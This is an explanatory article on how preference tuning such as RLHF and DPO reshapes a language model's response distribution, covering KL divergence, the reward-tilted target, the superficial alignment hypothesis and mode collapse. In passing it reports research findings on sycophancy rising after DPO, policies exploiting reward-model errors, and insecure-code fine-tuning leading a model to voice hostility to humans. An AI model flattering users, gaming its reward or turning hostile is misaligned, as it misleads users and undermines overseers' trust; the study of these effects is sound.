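# How preference tuning changes a language model's output distribution

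## Language models as distributions over responses, and how preference tuning updates them

Preference tuning takes a large language model that can already answer questions and trains it further on comparisons between responses. For each of many prompts, a person or another model has rated one response better than another. The training is meant to make responses like the better one more probable relative to responses like the worse one. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

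Researchers agree that preference tuning changes how a model answers, but disagree about how extensive the change is. The local view is that tuning modestly reweights responses the model could already give, while the global view is that it reshapes the whole distribution over responses. Comparing these views requires knowing which probabilities each side means and which starting model it measures the change from.

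### From tokens to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To produce a response, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end-of-response token.

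The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the response, with the end token last, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Then, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, set out,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

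The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a response. The probabilities of all complete responses to one prompt make up the response distribution.

Small changes in token probabilities can greatly change the probability of a long response, because the response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token in a 500-token response has probability 0.8, the response has a probability below one in $10^{48}$. Raising each token's probability by 2 per cent, to 0.816, makes the response about 20,000 times as likely.

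### The stages of training

Many openly documented models are trained in four stages. Pretraining fits the next-token probabilities to a very large body of text and yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example responses. Preference tuning follows, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. Preference tuning rewards responses that are preferred over others, whereas RLVR rewards responses that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known answer to a mathematics problem. RLVR uses many of the same methods as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but findings about RLVR do not necessarily apply to preference tuning.

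*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for the first three stages with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, fitted a model of human preferences to rankings on 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. *Tulu 3* (2024) added RLVR as a final stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept that order and published the checkpoints and data from every stage, so its models are convenient for studying how preference tuning changes the output distribution.

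The reference policy is the model from which preference tuning starts and against which researchers measure change. RLVR has a counterpart, which is usually a later model:

| Stage | Training signal | Usual starting model | Reference policy in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of existing text | Random weights | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | Base model | None |
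| Preference tuning | Comparisons between responses | SFT model | SFT model |
| RLVR | Automatic checks | Preference-tuned model | Preference-tuned model, or none |

The reference model changes from one training stage to the next. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained OLMo 2 models with the developers' published code, and each of its RLVR stages penalized distance from a frozen copy of the model that stage started with. Such a penalty limits drift within a stage but doesn't directly limit distance from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty from their RLVR stage to allow less restricted updates.

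The order of the training stages also varies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists Olmo 3 variants that go straight from the base model to RLVR, and an "Instruct" line whose supervised stage starts from another line's fine-tuned model. Lambert (2026) describes more elaborate recipes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepSeek R1's training returned to supervised fine-tuning after a round of reinforcement learning, and training for several 2026 models ends by distilling a set of specialist models into one.

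Comparing a base model with a finished chat model mixes the effects of every training stage in between, so it can't show which stage caused a change. Comparing checkpoints from each stage can separate these effects. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through RLVR.

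### What preference tuning optimises

Both RLHF and DPO need a rule that connects comparisons to a numerical score. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

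The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and when one response's reward is one unit higher, its probability rises to 73 per cent.

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, to the recorded comparisons. They then train the language model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, to solve

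$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and KL is a measure of distance defined below. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, so a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further to increase reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate and guards against a collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

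Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to do without the separate reward model. The objective has a known optimum, the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, renormalised. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

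$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x, y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(x, y)$ is how many times more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the reference policy. The data set $\mathcal{P}$ holds triples of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The other symbols are as before. When training starts, the model is identical to the reference policy, so the ratios for $y_w$ and $y_l$ are both 1 and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the relative size of the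 two ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely.

DPO recipes get their preference pairs from different sources. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference policy. For the "Think" models of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead took preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and dispreferred ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. These models were therefore trained on text that the reference policy did not generate and might rarely generate, so results from one kind of DPO data may not carry over to the other.

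### Measuring how far a model has moved

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over samples $x$ from $P$. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

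KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averages over the tuned model's samples and appears in the RLHF objective. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that this term penalizes a policy for placing probability where the reference would not. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference policy's samples and grows when the tuned model assigns much less probability to responses the reference policy produces.

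A tuned model can have a low reverse KL even if it has lost much of the reference policy's variety. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the tuned model gives one of them 99 per cent, the reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61 nats. As the other response's probability under the tuned model approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A model that discards responses holding nine tenths of the reference policy's probability mass and keeps the rest in their original proportions has a reverse KL of only 2.3 nats.

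The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two distributions alike. It compares each with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

In the two-response case, this measure is 0.19 nats. Its maximum is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Two models' distributions over whole responses may overlap so little that the measure is close to this maximum and no longer distinguishes large differences from very large ones. It is therefore better suited to single token positions.

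KL divergence has a further property that connects tokens to responses. By the chain rule, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states in its general form, the KL of a response is the expected sum of the KLs at its token positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

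*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the derivation for texts of fixed length. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the log ratio for a response is a sum of log ratios for its tokens. Averaging each token's log ratio over the possible tokens at its position, with the earlier text held fixed, gives the KL at that position.

The prefixes $y_{<t}$ in the formula are sampled from the tuned model. Running both models over some fixed text and adding up the token-level divergences gives a different, though still useful, quantity. The divergence in the formula has to be estimated, because there are too many possible responses to sum over. The simplest method samples responses from the tuned model and adds up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled tokens. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative.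 Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact next-token KL at each sampled position, and prove that this estimate is also correct on average and that its variance is never higher.

A 500-token response with an average KL of 0.02 nats per token has a total KL of 10 nats. This total could come from a small change at every position, since 0.02 nats is about what it takes to shift an even choice between two tokens to 60:40. It could also come from changes of 1 nat at each of ten positions, with the two models' distributions identical at the other 490. A change of 1 nat is roughly what occurs when a model that favoured one token by 80:20 comes to favour the other by 85:15. The average is 0.02 in both cases, so it does not show which positions changed.

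A small average can still add up to a large total. A model would also move 10 nats from the reference policy if it produced only responses from a set that the reference policy gave a combined probability of 1 in 22,000.

### Five senses of "local"

A claim that preference tuning makes only a local change can mean any of the following:

- The total distance is small: the KL divergence between the two response distributions is low.
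- Few token positions change: the next-token distributions agree almost everywhere and differ at a handful of places.
- No new responses appear: whatever the tuned model writes in a feasible number of samples, the reference policy could also have written in a feasible number.
- Only the trained prompts change: on prompts unlike those in the training data, the model answers as it did before.
- Few weights change, or the weights move only slightly.

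A change can be local in one of these senses and global in another. A model that always gives the reference policy's most probable response writes nothing new, but its responses no longer vary. If that response is 500 tokens long and the reference policy assigns each token a probability of 0.8, the reverse KL is 112 nats. Another model might differ from its reference only in the probabilities for the first word, which decides between a refusal and an answer. Everything after that word may read differently, even though the two models would continue any given opening in exactly the same way.

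Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared released checkpoints and found that SFT had moved the weights by about 15 per cent of their norm, while DPO stages had moved them by 0.1 per cent or less. Shiromani also measured how much each update changes next-token distributions on a fixed text, relative to a random weight change of the same size. This ratio was about 5 for SFT and ranged from 378 to 22,570 for DPO, so a very small weight update can have a large effect on the outputs. But the ratio is relative to the size of the update, and SFT moves the weights much further, so it does not show that DPO changes the outputs more in total.

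Counting changed weights is even less informative, because rounding can make an update look sparse. After the DPO stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 48 per cent of the weights were bit-for-bit identical to their starting values. Shiromani reran the recipe at higher numerical precision, rounded the result to the 16-bit format of the release, and got the same 48 per cent, which showed that rounding on storage had hidden small changes.

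Two researchers can disagree about whether DPO's effect is local or global and both be right, if one means that the weights barely move and the other means that sycophantic answers have doubled. A clearer question would specify the method and the reference policy. Researchers could then determine how far the tuned model's distribution is from the reference policy's, how many token positions account for that distance, whether the tuned model produces any responses that the reference policy would not have, and whether the change extends to prompts outside the training data.

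## The view that preference tuning reweights the reference policy locally

Supporters of the local view start from the objective that RLHF maximises. It has a closed-form solution in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on the response's reward, then rescaled. On this reading, preference tuning changes only how often the reference policy's responses appear. Supporters also cite experiments in which training on about a thousand examples turned a base model into a passable assistant.

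### Deriving the reward-tilted target

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The RLHF objective for that prompt is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

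This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, fixes that and defines the reward-tilted target:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Replacing each denominator with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ and taking $Z$ out of the sum gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

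The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the target is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, with the same constant. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the target differently, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Fan also lists the conditions: $\beta$ is positive, the rewards have an upper bound, and the policy gives no probability to responses that the reference policy rules out.

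Suppose the reference policy can give three responses, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | × 0.46 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | × 1.26 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | × 3.43 |

The weights sum to $Z = 2.15$. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, and the reverse KL to the reference policy is about 0.30 nats. This tilt is modest, but it changes the most likely response from A to B. The objective is 0.77 at the target and 0.50 at the reference policy. A policy that collapsed to always giving response C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, so at this $\beta$ its objective would be −0.30, lower than with no training.

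The ratio of any two tuned probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose B consists of two phrasings of one answer, with reference probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10. They end up at about 0.25 and 0.13, still two to one. Tuning to the optimum therefore preserves the odds between responses with equal reward, which is much of the local view's appeal.

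The target also preserves support, so a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but a very unlikely response stays very unlikely unless its reward advantage is large relative to $\beta$. For example, if a response has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward 2 units above all the others, then at $\beta = 1$ its tuned probability is about seven in a trillion, still too low for the response to appear in practice. A smaller $\beta$ magnifies the effect of every reward difference, and the opposing view builds on this.

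The same formula predicts how common any given behaviour becomes. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, in the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

The covariance is over the reference policy's own samples. Tuning makes sycophancy more common if sycophantic responses have higher exponentiated rewards on average than the rest, and leaves its frequency unchanged if the averages are equal. A researcher with enough samples from the reference policy and their rewards could therefore work out the optimal tuned model's behaviour without training it, though rare behaviours would need many more samples.

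### Tuning as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior over responses, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the tuned distribution as the posterior. Most later versions of this view repeat their interpretation.

Subtracting a constant from every reward so that none is above zero leaves the target distribution unchanged, because it multiplies every weight and $Z$ by the same factor. After the subtraction, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that response $y$ counts as good. With the reference policy as the prior, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each response given that it is good, which is the reward-tilted target.

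In the three-response example the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of counting as good are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. A program could draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with that probability. It would keep about 29 per cent of its draws, and those would follow the tuned distribution exactly. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat filtering and KL-regularised training as two ways of approximating one posterior, the first by sampling from it and the second by searching for weights that come close to it. The training is variational inference, because its objective is, up to the factor $\beta$, a lower bound on $\log Z$, the log-probability that a response drawn from the reference policy is good.

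They argue that the KL penalty is essential to this view. Without it, the objective is the average reward alone, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences exactly. As evidence they cite earlier reports of lost fluency and variety when developers maximised reward in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. They also point to generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution using forward KL and gets comparable results, although it is not equivalent to reward maximisation. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it.

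The collapse argument applies to the optimum, however, and real training runs stop before reaching it. A penalty rules out total collapse at the optimum, but a finite run without one need not collapse. Olmo 3's RLVR stage, for example, had no penalty and still produced usable models.

Korbak and colleagues concede several limits. They take the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy for what people want and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. The posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can represent. Their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. The tilt can produce a curve of that shape if rewards under the reference policy follow a normal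 distribution with standard deviation $s$, since the targets for different values of $\beta$ then have a reward gain of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But a training run keeps one $\beta$ and passes through intermediate policies, and the Bayesian reading does not imply that those policies lie on the same curve.

This view had reached textbooks by 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reference distribution a language prior and a trust region, meaning a neighbourhood that the policy is penalised for leaving. Fan extends the account to RLVR, where the target has the same form and only the source of the reward differs.

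*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used the equivalence to improve agents built on proprietary models without changing their weights. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small learned model to predict each attempt's eventual reward, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. If the predictions are accurate, the surviving attempts approach samples from the reward-tilted target as the number of attempts grows. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat baselines trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that does change the weights. On these tasks, then, reweighting a frozen model can yield gains comparable to those from reinforcement learning. But the rewards measured task success, not human preferences, and the scores do not show that a trained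 model ends up with the same distribution.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, says that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit". Korbak distinguishes this from the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that the policies RLHF produces in practice are best seen as conditioned versions of the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says it is plausible that many fine-tuned models are well understood as predictive models. Korbak also treats the prior (the original model) as a safeguard, because developers can never be sure they have the right reward, and a policy that stays near human text is more likely to act in ways people can follow.

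A looser version of this idea is that post-training reweights characters instead of responses. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model has learned to simulate many characters and that post-training updates a distribution over which of them the assistant is. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have responded that way and lowers the weight of the others. In support, they cite findings that features extracted from a base model's internal activations usually still work on the post-trained model. Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary describes the changes as "roughly within the space of existing personas". But *The Persona Selection Model* also allows for new abilities, such as using Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, and leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour persona selection explains.

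This version also allows very broad changes in behaviour, because even a simple reweighting of characters can alter responses to prompts far from the training data. Marks and colleagues use it to explain why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. In their account, the training examples are evidence for a malicious character, so fine-tuning gives that character more weight, and the model then responds as that character whatever the prompt.

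### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The empirical form of the local view is older than most of these restatements. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only selects the style and format in which it answers people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

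"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a model made by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 mostly written by the researchers. The training used no reinforcement learning or preference data. Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 test prompts and rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

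Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how little supervised fine-tuning data can move a base model to an assistant's style, whereas preference tuning usually starts after that move. DaVinci003 was also trained from a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate what RLHF contributed to it. The experiment supports the local view indirectly, because if a thousand demonstrations can produce most of the change from base model to assistant, the later stages may have little left to add.

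The evaluation method matters too, because preference ratings like those used for LIMA reward style and so tend to make alignment look like mostly a change of style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either grade-school mathematics or multi-step questions. The specialised models did far better on their tasks. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred those of the LIMA-tuned model, even though many of its answers were wrong.

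By 2025, papers were citing evidence both for and against the hypothesis. *EvoLM* (2025) cites the 2024 work as showing that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples, but also cites research in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviours from pretraining. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that much of the gap between base and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens. Token-rank measurements can test this claim. The paper's own results suggest that reasoning ability is less superficial than that.

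Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blamed part of the dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge" and replaced them with a quantity. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on the task. This length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights the program contains. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes this length small for many hard tasks.

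For some tasks, a very short program is enough to adapt a pretrained model. The pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested, from the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 families, scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. Reaching a model's best score could take a far longer program. SmolLM3's score on the same test levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. The definition fits both results because it specifies the target score, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length below which to call an adaptation superficial.

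They also found that the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version's score. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent for SmolLM3. The post-trained checkpoints combine every post-training stage, and the post-training data included the training sets for this benchmark, which could account for part of the effect.

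The 2026 version of the hypothesis is better defended than the original, but it is about how much information it takes to bring out an ability, not how far the response distribution moves. An instruction to answer only in French is a very short program, yet it changes nearly every response to an English prompt. So this version can be true even if preference tuning changes the distribution a great deal.

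### Every policy is some tilt

The mathematical argument has a similar gap. Take any policy $\pi$ with the same support as the reference policy and define a reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta) = \pi(y)$ and $Z = 1$, so $\pi$ is the reward-tilted target for this reward. Language models normally give every token nonzero probability, so almost any two models with the same vocabulary are tilts of each other.

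In the three-response example, a policy with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 is the optimum at $\beta = 1$ for rewards of −4.09, −3.40 and 2.28. This policy is 2.16 nats from the reference policy, seven times as far as the tilted policy in the table, and it almost always produces the third response. The formula fits both policies equally well, so it cannot by itself show that tuning is local.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a log-ratio reward of this form so that KL-regularised training produces exactly the distribution chosen in advance. In *EXACT*, a method for personalising responses, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) apply the same expression to a model that differs from the original only by words added to its prompt. Even an instruction to answer in French therefore has an implicit reward. DPO's implicit reward is this same log ratio, up to a term that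 cancels, so a DPO-trained model can be described as its reference policy tilted by its own implicit reward no matter how it behaves.

The target depends on the reward $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A developer who reports a large $\beta$ has therefore not shown that the model stayed close to its reference policy unless the scale of the reward is also known.

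The local view says something definite if the reward comes from outside the tuned model, as it normally does in RLHF. The formula then predicts that, for responses to one prompt,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

The log ratios should fall on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$ when plotted against reward, so responses with equal rewards should have equal ratios. A trained model could fail this test, but if it passes, it is a reweighting of the kind the theory describes, though possibly a drastic one.

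The view can also be made specific by bounding the distance between the target and the reference policy. If the rewards for a prompt span a range $R$, the reverse KL from the target to the reference policy is at most $R^2/(8\beta^2)$. This holds because the KL accumulates with the variance of the reward as the tilt strengthens, and a quantity confined to a range $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$. For the example in the table, the bound is 0.5 nats and the actual KL is 0.30 nats. The bound is useful when the reward range is similar to $\beta$, but it barely constrains the KL when the range is many times larger. Measured KL budgets are needed to tell which case applies to real models.

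All of this describes the optimum, but training may stop far from it. The identity $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ shows that a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. If a policy drops responses that hold half of the target's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, it loses $\beta \log 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 0.07 units of reward, which a small error in the reward model could easily outweigh. The target preserves the reference policy's support, but the objective only weakly penalizes a trained policy for losing part of it.

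Fan claims the equivalence only for targets, and notes that many RLHF algorithms optimise substitutes for the exact objective. The objective also averages over only the training prompts, so the formula does not predict responses to other prompts, even though the same updated weights produce them.

An experiment with reference resets shows that the training procedure affects the final policy, even when the theoretical optimum is the same. In a reset, developers replace the reference policy with the current model and continue training. At the optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $k$ rounds should give the same result as one round at $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two procedures matched on the reward model's score, but resets did significantly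 better on the true reward, which the reward model only approximates. Two policies at the same optimum would have had the same true reward, so at least one of the procedures had not reached the distribution that the formula describes.

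## The view that preference tuning reshapes the whole distribution

Supporters of the global view accept the reward-tilted target but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They argue that, at commonly used values of β, the target can put nearly all its probability on a few responses that the reference policy seldom gave. Some add that training concentrates the policy even more than the target does. In an older version of the view, tuning turns a text predictor into an agent.

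### What a small β does to the example

The exponential in the target turns a fixed difference in reward into a fixed ratio of probabilities, and the normalising total, $Z$, makes every response's probability depend on the rewards of all the others. Both effects were mild in the three-response example, which had β = 1. With the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a smaller β gives very different results:

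| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 12.70 |

B's reward is twice the reference policy's average. Tuning makes B more likely at β = 1 but about 2,200 times less likely at β = 0.1. B's reward is the same in both cases, but at β = 0.1 C's weight is so large that it accounts for almost all of $Z$.

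This near-total collapse has a reverse KL of only 2.30 nats, and lowering β further would barely raise it. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference policy restricted to its highest-reward responses, and the reverse KL approaches minus the log of the probability that the reference policy gave those responses, here $-\ln 0.1$. The reverse KL that the RLHF objective penalises can therefore stay small even when the model almost stops producing responses that made up 90% of the reference policy's probability.

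The KL penalty is small when a model collapses onto a kind of response that the reference policy already produces often, such as responses with an opinion, a format or an opening line that a tenth of them share. The penalty is far larger when the model collapses onto one exact text of several hundred tokens, because the reference policy gives any such text a tiny probability.

A β of 0.1 is within the usual range for RLHF and DPO, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives as 0.01 to 0.1. Some earlier systems adjusted β during training to keep the KL near a chosen level, but Lambert reports that developers have gone back to a small fixed β and that many RLVR recipes have no KL term. Since only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, the example applies to real runs if their rewards differ by amounts like 1 or 2. Under the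 Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the higher-reward response 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 2, so such differences are not unusual.

### Collapse in the optimum itself

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument. They compare the probabilities of two responses under the policy that perfectly optimizes the objective. The log odds of one response over the other under this policy equal the log odds under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β.

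When the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability after tuning depends only on the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. An error of 0.1 in the reward model would have the same effect.

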